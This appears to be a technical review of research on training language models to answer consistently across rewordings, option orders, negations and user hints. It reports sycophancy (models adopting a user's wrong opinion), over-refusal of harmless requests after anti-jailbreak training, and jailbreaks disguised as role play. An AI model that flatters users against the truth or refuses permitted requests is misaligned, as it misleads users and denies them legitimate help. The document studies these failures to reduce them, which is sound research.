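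Training a model to give the same answer to reworded questions can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on how its errors are distributed. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 40 per cent of the time. On the first, the wrong answers are split evenly among three alternatives, so each appears 20 per cent of the time. The right answer is the most common, so training for agreement can push accuracy towards 100 per cent. On the second, the model gives the same wrong answer the other 60 per cent of the time, so the same training pushes accuracy towards zero.

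The argument for Con-RAG is that most questions resemble the first, because a model is unlikely to invent the same answer across different wordings and documents. Faghih and colleagues' results support this for mathematics. On GSM8K, the majority answer across wordings was more accurate than the average wording for all 13 models, by 2.0 to 5.1 points. On SimpleQA, where most models got fewer than one question in ten right, the majority verdict (right or wrong) was less accurate than the average wording for 11 of the 13. This comparison somewhat understates the value of agreement, because it groups all wrong answers together even when they differ.

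Con-RAG's own results on TriviaQA, with the small model Qwen2.5-3B, separate the effects of the two possible rewards:

| Reward | Exact match | Right answer appears in the output | Agreement across rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% |
| Consistency only | 51.5% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 68.0% | 81.8% |

Training for consistency alone didn't make the model collapse, and it raised exact-match accuracy by 9.5 points. But the share of outputs that contained the right answer rose by only one point, so most of the gain seems to come from the model stating answers in the expected form rather than getting more questions right. More impressively, adding the consistency reward to the accuracy reward raised exact-match accuracy by 6 points and the share of outputs containing the right answer by 7.6 points, as the last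 two rows show.

The consistency-only result also depended on labels indirectly, because the model that wrote the rewordings was given the right answers. Without them, it sometimes changed the question, for example from a person's nationality to their ethnic background. On HotpotQA, exact-match accuracy was 36.4 per cent on rewordings written with the right answer and 27.4 per cent on those written without it. Rewarding agreement on rewordings written without the answer would sometimes train the model to give the same answer to different questions.

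For questions that need longer answers, Con-RAG's training used no correct answers. A small KL penalty kept the model close to the original to discourage it from giving stock answers. Another language model judged accuracy. On ELI5, which asks for explanations in simple terms, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 74 to 78 per cent and agreement rose from 62.8 to 72.7 per cent. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, agreement rose from 53.2 to 59.3 per cent, but accuracy fell from 61 to 59 per cent.

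That two-point loss may be noise. When the researchers varied the number of comparisons per answer, accuracy on Natural Questions ranged from 59 to 63 per cent. Most of the reported accuracies are whole percentages, so the test may have had as few as 100 questions. A model trained on ELI5 and tested on Natural Questions scored 57 per cent, so it had lost some accuracy but had not simply learned stock answers.

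### Teaching a model to check its own rewordings

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) used supervised fine-tuning instead of a penalty or reward. The training examples teach the model to restate the question, paraphrase it and check that the same option is still right before answering. Choi measured consistency by calculating a model's accuracy on each of three wordings of a question, taking the standard deviation of the three figures, and averaging over questions. The published score is the negative base-2 logarithm of this average. The table converts it back to percentage points and shows each result before and after fine-tuning.

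| Model | Subject | Accuracy | Spread across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 78.1%, 79.8% | 22.0, 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 73.8%, 68.5% | 26.4, 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | General knowledge | 69.7%, 73.5% | 15.8, 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 34.4%, 40.5% | 15.1, 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | General knowledge | 80.2%, 82.1% | 13.9, 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 94.2%, 95.1% | 4.5, 3.5 |

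Accuracy and consistency both improved in four of the six rows. Llama became more consistent on mathematics but lost 5.3 points of accuracy, which Choi calls a minor decline and a possible trade-off. Mistral gained 6.1 points of accuracy on mathematics but became slightly less consistent.

The improvement in Llama's consistency is probably overstated. Choi kept only questions on which Llama-3.1-8B was inconsistent, meaning that it chose the right option in all eight orderings of the options for only one or two of the three wordings. Almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent on these questions. As expected from this selection, Llama started with the largest spread and improved the most. The accuracy gains, too, are measured only against the model before fine-tuning.

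### Training a model to ignore a user's opinion

A misleading hint can change a model's answer as easily as rewording the question. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt the user's opinion even when it is wrong. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats sycophancy as a failure of consistency. If a user adds "I like answer A" to a question, the model should answer as it would without the remark.

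They tested bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), a method from earlier work by Chua and co-authors. The model first answers a clean question, and the researchers save its response y. They then add a sentence in which the user prefers a wrong option, and fine-tune the model to give the saved response to the longer prompt:

loss = −log π(y | prompt with the misleading cue)

BCT doesn't need correct answers to train on, but a model can't minimize the BCT loss by giving every question the same answer. The training targets are responses saved from the model before training, and these differ from question to question. The symmetric KL loss has no fixed target, because training can change both distributions, so a model can minimize it by giving every question the same answer.

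Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which reduces the squared distance between the two prompts' activations at the final tokens they share. The researchers trained models with each method on other question sets and tested them on MMLU. Each cell in the table shows the results for the original model, BCT and ACT, in that order.

| Model | Wrong suggestion avoided | MMLU accuracy without a suggestion |
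|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9%, 61.7%, 64.0% | 61.0%, 61.6%, 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4%, 80.0%, 82.4% | 76.9%, 78.7%, 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1%, 74.0%, 73.3% | 65.9%, 66.0%, 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8%, 79.5%, 80.1% | 81.4%, 82.3%, 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0%, 89.2%, 86.7% | 90.3%, 89.1%, 87.8% |

BCT changed accuracy by −1.2 to +1.8 points, and ACT by −2.5 to +1.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, had the least sycophancy to remove and lost accuracy under both methods, although its loss under BCT was within the margin of error. These results are from the best runs in a search over learning rates that took accuracy into account, so a developer who tunes less carefully might lose more.

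Accuracy depended far more on which model wrote the saved responses than on the choice between BCT and ACT. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3 to 66.4 per cent. Fine-tuning it on its own responses avoided nearly all of that loss.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds a control group that received ordinary instruction tuning. On new multiple-choice questions, instruction tuning reduced sycophancy by 9 points and BCT by 5.8, so extra fine-tuning may explain some of the benefit that earlier studies credited to consistency training. BCT also worsened results by 14.4 points on prompts that contained a misleading argument. The study's explanation is that BCT taught the model to engage politely with other views rather than push back.

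Models can also learn to ignore too much. Irpan and colleagues applied BCT to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role play. On one test, the share of jailbreaks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. But on a test of harmless requests that look harmful, the share it answered also fell, from 98.1 to 73.1 per cent. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, accepts that only some prompts should get the same answer whatever kind of user sends them, because much of a model's usefulness comes from inferring who the user is and responding accordingly.

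A related limitation of the sycophancy test is that the user always suggests a wrong answer, so a model could score well by ignoring users altogether, including those who correct a real mistake.

If the saved response to the clean question is wrong, BCT also trains the model to repeat that error more reliably. Irpan and colleagues warned that this could make a model consistently unsafe, and they kept only jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the undisguised request. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) is about this danger, and *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that such training can worsen harmful tendencies a model already has. An equivalent filter for factual questions would require the right answers, and a developer who has those can train for accuracy directly.

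## Can a model be trained to ignore the order of options?

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question shouldn't depend on the order of the options or the wording of the question. Training a model on shuffled options reduces position bias but doesn't remove it, while changing the network so that order can't affect the answer removes it completely. The effect of changing the network on accuracy has varied across experiments, from a gain of almost nine points to a loss of about six.

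### Why a transformer depends on order

Attention takes a weighted average over tokens, and an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Transformers get information about order from position encodings, which mark each token's position, and from the causal mask, which lets each token draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) cites a proof that the causal mask alone is enough to reconstruct the order. Because of the mask, the network's internal representation of Canberra contains information about the other three cities if Canberra is option D, but not if it is option A.

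Moving an option usually changes its letter as well as its position. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately in models that choose an option without writing out their reasoning. When the options stayed in place and only their letters changed, Gemma 4 12B changed 9.1 per cent of its answers and Qwen3-8B changed 14.0 per cent. When the options moved but kept their letters, the figures were 12.0 and 22.7 per cent, so position mattered more than the letter.

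### How large is the bias?

Reasoning reduces position bias in most models. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning on MMLU, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions of the right answer fell from 12.1 to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but stayed at 3.6 for GPT-5.2. In other languages the gap was often larger, even with reasoning, reaching 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 for Qwen3-32B in Arabic.

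Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length before answering as nearly immune, although their measure can miss individual flips.

Position bias also affects models that judge which of two responses is better, a common way to grade other models. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed models each pair in both orders. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot responses, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the same response both times for only 25.2 per cent of the pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. For the rest, it chose the same position twice. Its accuracy was still 59.6 per cent, because choosing by position is right in one of the two orders. Consistency rose to 68.2 per cent when the model reasoned first, and the larger Qwen3-32B reached 83.4 per cent before any extra training.

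### Why averaging over orders can't raise the loss

Suppose a developer runs a model on every order of the options and averages the probabilities it gives to each option. The averaged prediction can't depend on the order. With K orders, and pₖ for the probability of the right option in order k, any convex loss ℓ satisfies

ℓ( (1/K) Σₖ pₖ ) ≤ (1/K) Σₖ ℓ(pₖ)

By Jensen's inequality, the log loss of the averaged probability is no higher than the mean of the log losses for each order. If the right option gets 0.9 in one order and 0.5 in the other, the log losses are 0.105 and 0.693, with a mean of 0.399. The averaged probability is 0.7, which has a loss of 0.357. Averaging also lowers the Brier score by exactly the variance of the probability across orders. In this example, the score falls by 0.04, from 0.13 to 0.09.

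For every model that depends on the order of the options, averaging its predictions over all orders gives an invariant predictor whose expected loss is no higher. This assumes that the right answer is the same in every order and that all orders are equally common. If a benchmark usually puts the right answer at C, a model biased towards C may do better on it than the averaged predictor would. It also doesn't follow that a network answering in a single pass could learn to reproduce the average.

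Accuracy has no such guarantee, because it depends only on which option gets the highest probability. If there are two options and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.51 in one order and 0.10 in the other, it is right in one of the two orders. The average is 0.305, so the averaged prediction is wrong in both, even though the mean log loss falls from 1.49 to 1.19. Averaging can also raise accuracy. If the two probabilities are 0.49 and 0.90, the model is again right in one order, but the average is 0.695, so the averaged prediction is right in both.

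Averaging usually helps in practice. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) tested three small models on four datasets, and averaging raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was Phi-2 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, where accuracy fell from 55.2 to 45.5 per cent. The 55.2 was measured with the options in their original order, but the choice of order can't explain the drop, because Phi-2's accuracy varied little between orders (a standard deviation of 1.1 points).

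### Training on shuffled options

The simplest method is to shuffle the options of every training question. Teng and colleagues did this with 9,100 questions, some about sorting bank customers' messages or choosing a tool for a software agent. Before training, shuffling the options once changed 11.9 per cent of Gemma's answers and 20.0 per cent of Qwen's. These figures fell to 7.1 and 7.4 per cent after one pass through the data, and to 5.6 and 6.0 per cent after three. Accuracy rose by about a percentage point over the same training, but the bias levelled off well above zero.

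Sorting the options alphabetically before prompting the model makes its answers exactly invariant to their original order, because every shuffle then produces the same prompt. This didn't reduce accuracy. But the model still depends on position, and alphabetical order now determines which option benefits. Sorting from Z to A instead changed 7.2 per cent of Gemma's answers and 8.5 per cent of Qwen's.

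Guda and colleagues add a training penalty, computed without the correct answers, for how much each option's log-probability varies across orders. A model could bring this penalty to zero by always giving each option a probability of 25 per cent, so they also penalize entropy, which is highest when probabilities are equal. Across their models and datasets, this training cut the variance of the probabilities by 59 per cent on average. On datasets not used in training, the relative change in average accuracy ranged from −8.5 to +42 per cent, compared with the models without this training. The entropy penalty rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right, so it could worsen overconfidence.

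### Rewarding the same choice in every order

Ordinary GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt. If a model always chooses option A, all its responses to a given prompt earn the same reward, whether A is right or wrong, so the model learns nothing from either order of the options.

Permutation-aware GRPO, the method of Zheng and colleagues, pools the responses to different orders:

1. Show each four-option question in five orders, namely the original, its three rotations (BCDA, CDAB and DABC) and its reverse. Show each pair of responses in both orders.
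2. Sample several answers to each order and translate the letters back into the options they stand for.
3. Give each answer +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, with small adjustments for length and format.
4. Add λ times a consistency reward. For four-option questions, this is +1 if the answer matches the single most common choice across all the orders and −1 otherwise. For pairs, it is +1 if matched answers from the two orders agree and −1 if they don't.
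5. Compute GRPO's advantage with the mean and standard deviation of the whole pool instead of those for a single order.

The model that always chooses A now gets a positive advantage in the order where A is right and a negative advantage in the other orders, so it learns to choose an option by its content.

Like any reward for agreement, the consistency reward can reinforce a wrong answer when most of the answers are wrong. Suppose the model answers a question once in each of the five orders, with λ set to 1, as Zheng and colleagues did. If three answers are "Canberra" and two are "Sydney", each right answer earns 2 and each wrong one −2, which gives advantages of +0.82 and −1.22. If three are "Sydney" and two are "Canberra", the accuracy and consistency rewards cancel, so every answer earns 0 and the model learns nothing. With λ = 2, "Sydney" would earn +1 and "Canberra" −1, so training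 would favor the wrong answer. When Zheng and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 2 for Llama, accuracy fell on all seven of their benchmarks, by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

They tested multiple-choice questions in all 24 orders and pairs in both. Each cell shows accuracy with plain GRPO, then with the permutation-aware version.

| Model | GPQA | ARC-Challenge | TinyMMLU | MT-Bench (judging) | JudgeBench (judging) |
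|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5%, 32.1% | 89.0%, 89.3% | 67.3%, 67.9% | 75.7%, 77.6% | 48.2%, 57.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.4%, 42.3% | 94.6%, 95.0% | 56.6%, 73.2% | 78.1%, 78.8% | 50.4%, 60.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.2%, 54.1% | 95.3%, 96.0% | 85.2%, 86.8% | 81.0%, 81.4% | 61.4%, 59.4% |

The 56.6 per cent reported for Qwen3-8B on TinyMMLU after training looks like a misprint, since the untrained model scored 67.4. In the other 20 comparisons across the seven benchmarks, accuracy rose after consistency training in 18 and fell in two, by 2.0 and 2.4 points.

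But plain GRPO alone removed most of the inconsistency. On MT-Bench, it raised Llama's consistency from 25.2 to 80.6 per cent, and the new method raised it to 88.0. Using the consistency reward without the pooled advantage raised consistency to 83.1 per cent but lowered accuracy by half a point.

The trained model had also learned to handle the change it practised, in which the options' labels and order change together, better than a change to either one alone. On PreferenceBench, another judging test, Llama was 87.2 per cent consistent when both changed, 62.8 per cent when only the labels changed and 66.9 per cent when only the order changed.

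### Removing order from the network

Set-based prompting, which McIlroy-Young and co-authors introduced in 2024, starts every option at the same position number and prevents the tokens of one option from attending to those of another. The output therefore can't depend on the order of the options. But accuracy falls because the network wasn't pretrained on text in this form. In Teng and colleagues' tests without further training, set-based prompting scored 48.1 per cent with Gemma and 50.9 per cent with Qwen, while ordinary prompting scored 75.9 and 66.2 per cent on a similar set of questions.

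Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, tried to repair this by fine-tuning two Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on MMLU questions in the set format. Their loss compares the right option with its strongest rival:

loss = max(0, 1 − (p − n))

where p is the average log-probability per token of the right option and n is the highest such value among the wrong ones. If p is −1.0 and n is −1.5, the loss is 0.5, and it reaches zero once the gap is 1. This training raised accuracy in the set format. On CommonsenseQA, which was not in the training data, the fine-tuned models got more questions right than the original models had got right in at least one of two orders. Perplexity on Wikipedia text barely changed for the base model (12.66 before, 12.76 after).

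Ordinary cross-entropy on the words of the right answer lowered accuracy instead. Brown and McIlroy think this is because it doesn't lower the probability of a wrong option that is nearly as probable as the right one. They also trained a control group on questions in the usual format but tested it in the set format, which it had not been trained on. Their results therefore show that a model can learn the set format, but not whether it ends up as accurate as a model trained and tested in the usual format.

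Egressy and Stühmer make that comparison with Set-LLM, which goes further by letting the prompt's tokens attend in both directions:

1. Remove the ordinary position numbers.
2. Remove the causal mask from the prompt, so that its tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.
3. Number the tokens again, starting every option from the same position. If the question fills positions 0 to 5, every option starts at 6.
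4. Block attention between different options.

After the first two steps, the network treats its input as an unordered bag of words. The third step restores word order within each piece of text. The fourth is necessary because several options now share the same position numbers. Without it, the network couldn't distinguish the set "Paris is great, London is awful" from the set "Paris is awful, London is great".

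Egressy and Stühmer prove that reordering the options only reorders the internal vectors at each layer, so the final output stays exactly the same. In practice they needed 32-bit arithmetic, because rounding errors also depend on order. With Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge, the bag of words scored 32.1 per cent, and adding the new position numbers raised this to 51.3. Blocking attention between options raised it further to 57.8, compared with 55.2 for ordinary fine-tuning.

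Set-LLM did better still after both versions were given some more instruction training. The middle columns show the ordinary model's accuracy averaged over the different option orders, and the share of questions it got right in every order tested.

| Base model | Benchmark | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, every order | Set-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | ARC-Challenge | 56.3% | 26.9% | 65.0% |
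| Gemma 7B | CommonsenseQA | 85.5% | 79.1% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ARC-Challenge | 74.2% | 53.1% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CommonsenseQA | 84.0% | 77.9% | 85.3% |

Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's average in 18 of 20 comparisons. Both versions had the same training, so this is good evidence that exact invariance need not reduce accuracy.

Teng and colleagues got a worse result. With Gemma, their version of Set-LLM was 4.9 points less accurate than a model trained on the same data with ordinary prompts, and with Qwen it was 5.8 points less accurate. It was about as accurate on two tasks that were in the training data, but 12 to 16 points less accurate on one that was not. They attribute the loss to two-way attention, which changes how every layer of a pretrained network works. Fine-tuning repairs this for the tasks in the training data, but less well for tasks that rely on knowledge from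 pretraining. Egressy and Stühmer, however, found that Set-LLM transferred well between their four benchmarks, although these are fairly similar. Teng and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own method, and had to reimplement Set-LLM because its code was not public.

Their method, Prism-1, keeps the causal mask within each option, so the network reads every option as if it were the only one. It computes a score s for each option from the log-odds that the option is correct, then sets

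probability of option o = exp(s(o)) / Σ exp(s(o′))

where the sum runs over all the options. Prism-1 was 0.9 points less accurate than ordinary trained prompting with Gemma and 0.1 points more accurate with Qwen. On the task missing from the training data, it was still about 4 points behind. When Teng and colleagues let the options attend to one another, accuracy fell by 5.2 and 2.9 points.

### The cost of averaging at run time

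Averaging over orders needs no training, but the number of orders grows quickly, from 24 for four options to 40,320 for eight. Guda and colleagues processed the question once and reused the result for every order, which saved 36 to 55 per cent of the tokens. Even with a 55 per cent saving, 24 orders use about as many tokens as 11 ordinary runs.

A cheaper version averages only the rotations, so that each option appears once in each place. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, measured the benefit of each extra run on two small Qwen3 models:

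| Model | Accuracy with 1, 2 and 4 orders | Answers that flip, 1 and 4 orders | ECE, 1 and 4 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 49.4%, 52.9%, 54.8% | 42%, 19% | 0.18, 0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.4%, 70.6%, 71.2% | 28%, 15% | 0.24, 0.08 |

Most of the accuracy gain comes from the second run. Some answers still flip after four runs because averaging over the rotations of a list can give a different result from averaging over the rotations of its reverse. ECE falls because accuracy rises while disagreement between orders lowers the model's average confidence. Khan and colleagues got similar accuracy whether they averaged probabilities, averaged log-probabilities or took a vote. They also cite a finding that averaging can reduce flips partly by producing the same wrong answer in every order.

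Teng and colleagues compared most of these approaches on the same five sets of questions. Each cell gives the result for Gemma 4 12B, then for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Runs per question | Accuracy | Changed by one shuffle | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shuffled options | 1 | 80.4%, 77.9% | 7.1%, 7.4% | 77.8%, 74.3% |
| Same, averaged over rotations | One per option | 81.0%, 77.9% | 2.3%, 3.0% | 80.5%, 76.6% |
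| Set-LLM (their version) | 1 | 75.5%, 72.1% | 0, 0 | 75.5%, 72.1% |
| Prism-1 | 1 | 79.5%, 78.0% | 0, 0 | 79.5%, 78.0% |

Averaging over rotations is a good choice for a developer who can't retrain the model and whose prompts list only a few options. With 20 options it takes 20 runs, while an invariant network takes one.

### When order carries information

Some lists lose information when shuffled. "All of the above" makes sense only at the end of a list, and "both A and B" refers to different options once the letters are reassigned. Rankings, dated entries and the steps of a recipe also depend on order.

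The convexity argument fails when the right answer depends on the order of the list. Suppose the question is which of two search results ranked higher. A perfect model gives the right result a probability of 1 in each order, so its log loss is 0. Averaging its predictions over both orders gives each result a probability of 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.69.

Brown and McIlroy saw this problem when they used set-based prompting for summaries. They split 20-sentence excerpts from company reports into four groups and removed the order between the groups. The summaries were clearly worse than those from ordinary prompts, and fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions didn't help. In their published example, the ordinary summary covered the company's early growth, the pandemic and how the company responded, while the set-based summary mentioned only the response.

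Another limitation of Prism-1 is that it scores each option separately. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that it is poorly suited to questions such as "which is the odd one out?", where the answer depends on the other options. Set-LLM can still compare options because the tokens of the answer attend to all of them. It removes order only from the parts of a prompt that the developer has marked as sets, so someone has to decide which lists to mark.

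## Can a model be trained to respect negation, reversal and the rules of probability?

Unlike reordering a list of options, negating a claim should change a model's answer, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. If exactly one of three labels applies, their probabilities must also add up to 1, and "this animal is a dog" can't be more probable than "this animal is a mammal". Probabilities that obey all these rules are called coherent. A model should also be able to reverse facts. If it has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it should also know that the capital of Australia is Canberra.

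Penalizing a small model during training for contradictions between a claim and its negation can remove nearly all of them without lowering its accuracy, as long as the training also moves its answers towards the truth. Coherence alone has not made models more accurate.

### How often models contradict themselves

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared two models on 160 short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For each label, they asked both models whether it applied and, in a separate query, whether it did not. The models were Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B, which answered without reasoning.

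| Model and source of the probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "No" to both, of 480 pairs | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated number | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |

For the label "entailment", Qwen's token probabilities averaged 0.11 for the claim that the label applied and 0.42 for the claim that it didn't, a total of 0.53 when it should be 1. The probabilities Qwen stated in its answers added up to more than 1, so part of the inconsistency comes from how the probability is obtained. Jev did well on these pairs but worse on triples, where its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Li and colleagues cite a separate finding that GPT-5 is almost perfectly consistent on a claim and its negation, so these figures may not apply to the strongest models.

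Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested 12 base models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They estimated how strongly a model accepts a word as the end of a sentence, then calculated the probability that a logical rule holds, treating the acceptances as independent. A model passes an example if this probability is higher than it would be if every acceptance were 0.5. The negation rule requires a model to accept exactly one of "a golden retriever is a dog" and "a golden retriever is not a dog". The models passed on only 16 to 23 per cent of examples, compared with about half for random guesses.

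Larger models did worse on two other rules, forward implication and transitivity. Under forward implication, if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal. Transitivity adds the premise that every dog is a mammal. Each table cell gives the pass rate of the smallest model tested in a family, then that of the largest.

| Family | Forward implication | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million and 12 billion | 79.7%, 45.2% | 81.0%, 40.4% |
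| Llama 3, 1 and 8 billion | 68.7%, 50.0% | 52.7%, 35.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 and 14 billion | 82.8%, 64.1% | 76.4%, 56.4% |

The scoring explains some of this. If a model accepts "dog" with probability p₁ and "mammal" with probability p₂, the implication from "dog" to "mammal" holds with probability 1 − p₁(1 − p₂), and the pass mark is 0.75. A model that accepts neither word (0.1 and 0.1) therefore passes with 0.91, while one that accepts both but prefers "dog" (0.9 and 0.6) fails with 0.64. Larger models tended to prefer the more specific word, perhaps because people rarely write that a golden retriever is a mammal. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

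*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that methods which nearly always report confidence close to 1 look more consistent than they are. With a method whose confidence varied more widely, 31 per cent of the implication checks failed.

### Why predicting text leaves contradictions

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves with a simple case that a model can predict text as well as possible and still contradict itself. Suppose half the writers in a collection of texts assert a claim and the other half deny it, and writing style reveals a writer's side 75 per cent of the time. The best possible predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.75 after a prompt in the first group's style and 0.25 after a prompt in the second group's style.

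Both numbers are correct forecasts of what the author would write. But a user who asks the same question in two styles gets two different answers, and more training text can't fix this, because the predictor is already perfect. Making the answers consistent across styles would therefore make the model worse at predicting text, but it need not make its answers less accurate, since the style of a question is usually no evidence about whether the claim is true.

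### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), GPT-4 generated fictional celebrity names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random so that no model could have seen the facts before. Some facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others always put the description first. A model trained on name-first facts could give the film when prompted with the name, but not the name when prompted with the film.

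*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the reversal curse partly to the training objective. Next-token prediction raises the probability of the film after the name, but not of the name after the film unless some text presents the fact in that order. Most facts appear rarely in any collection of text, even one as large as the whole internet, so many appear in only one order.

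Reverse training, the remedy that Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) propose in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, uses every training text twice:

1. Train on the text in its normal order.
2. Reverse the order of the words, but keep chosen strings such as names intact. The example becomes "A Journey Through Time of director the is Daphne Barrington".
3. Train on the reversed text with the same next-token loss.

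With reverse training, the model also has to predict the name after the film. The method doubles the number of training tokens, so it can be compared with ordinary training in two ways. With the same amount of original text, Golovneva and colleagues report better results on standard tasks, but the reverse-trained model also gets twice as much computation. With the same computation, they report far better results on reversal tasks. The gain on standard tasks therefore doesn't show that reverse training maintains performance on those tasks when computation is the limit. That gain is more relevant to a developer who is running out of text.

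An alternative is to use masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. They suffer less from the reversal curse, which is usually described as a failure to infer "B is A" from "A is B". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also points out that this inference isn't always valid. "A golden retriever is a dog" doesn't mean that every dog is a golden retriever, so training a model to reverse every statement would teach it falsehoods. The invented celebrities avoid this problem because each description fits only one person.

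### One contradiction, several repairs

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and "not A" a probability of 0.4. The two add up to 1.2, so at least one is wrong, but they can be made coherent in many ways. The last two columns give the squared error summed over both answers.

| Repair | P(A), P(not A) | Error if A is true | Error if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
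| Keep the answer about "not A" | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Divide both by 1.2 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Subtract 0.1 from both | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Keep the answer about A | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |

Of these repairs, only subtracting 0.1 from both lowers the error whether A is true or false. It moves the answers to the nearest coherent pair, and by a theorem that Dragonevskiy extends from earlier work, such a move always lowers the total squared error. This is because coherent probabilities form a convex set that contains every possible outcome, and moving from a point outside a convex set to its nearest point brings you closer to everything in the set.

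The guaranteed reduction in error is only 0.02, and it applies to the two answers combined. If A is true, the error on the original question alone rises from 0.04 to 0.09. We also can't tell from coherence whether 0.6 or 0.8 is nearer the truth. For that we need evidence about A, or about which wording the model handles better. If the model tends to misread negated questions, keeping 0.8 is the better choice.

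Dragonevskiy applied the nearest-point repair to an untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 per cent on pairs of equivalent wordings, where the repair moved some answers further from the truth.

### Penalties for breaking a rule

One way to train a model to obey a rule is the semantic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds. Earlier work by Calanzone and co-authors fine-tuned language models with a loss tied to a fixed set of facts and rules. For negation, with p for the probability of A and q for that of "not A", the semantic loss as Richardson and colleagues define it is

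loss = −ln [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

If a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and "not A" a probability of 0.4, it contradicts itself, because the two add up to more than 1. Yet the loss for this pair is 0.58, lower than the 0.65 for the coherent pair 0.6 and 0.4. This happens because the formula treats the two answers as independent events, although A and "not A" can never be true together. The loss reaches zero only when the model gives one claim a probability of 1 and the other 0, even if it picks the wrong one. It therefore suits facts with known answers but encourages overconfidence on uncertain questions.

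Dragonevskiy used a penalty that avoids this problem:

penalty = |p + q − 1| / 2

The penalty is the profit that a bettor could guarantee by treating the model's probabilities as prices. In the example, the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and "not A" 0.4, so the bettor sells half a bet on each, for 0.40 and 0.20. Exactly one of the bets wins, so the bettor pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.10 whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The penalty is zero for any coherent pair, such as 0.6 and 0.4. A similar term penalized differences between the model's answers to Russian and English versions of the same question.

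The control models were trained only on the right answers to factual questions. In the first experiment, adding the penalty removed the contradictions but lowered accuracy. The second experiment added a Brier term on claims with known answers, reduced the penalty's weight and kept the best checkpoint from each run. The last column shows accuracy on questions that require a chain of comparisons.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Typical penalty on negation | Facts | Chains |
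|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, facts only | 0.331 | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| Facts and penalty | 0.003 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Second experiment, facts only | 0.282 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Facts, penalty and Brier term | 0.0015 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

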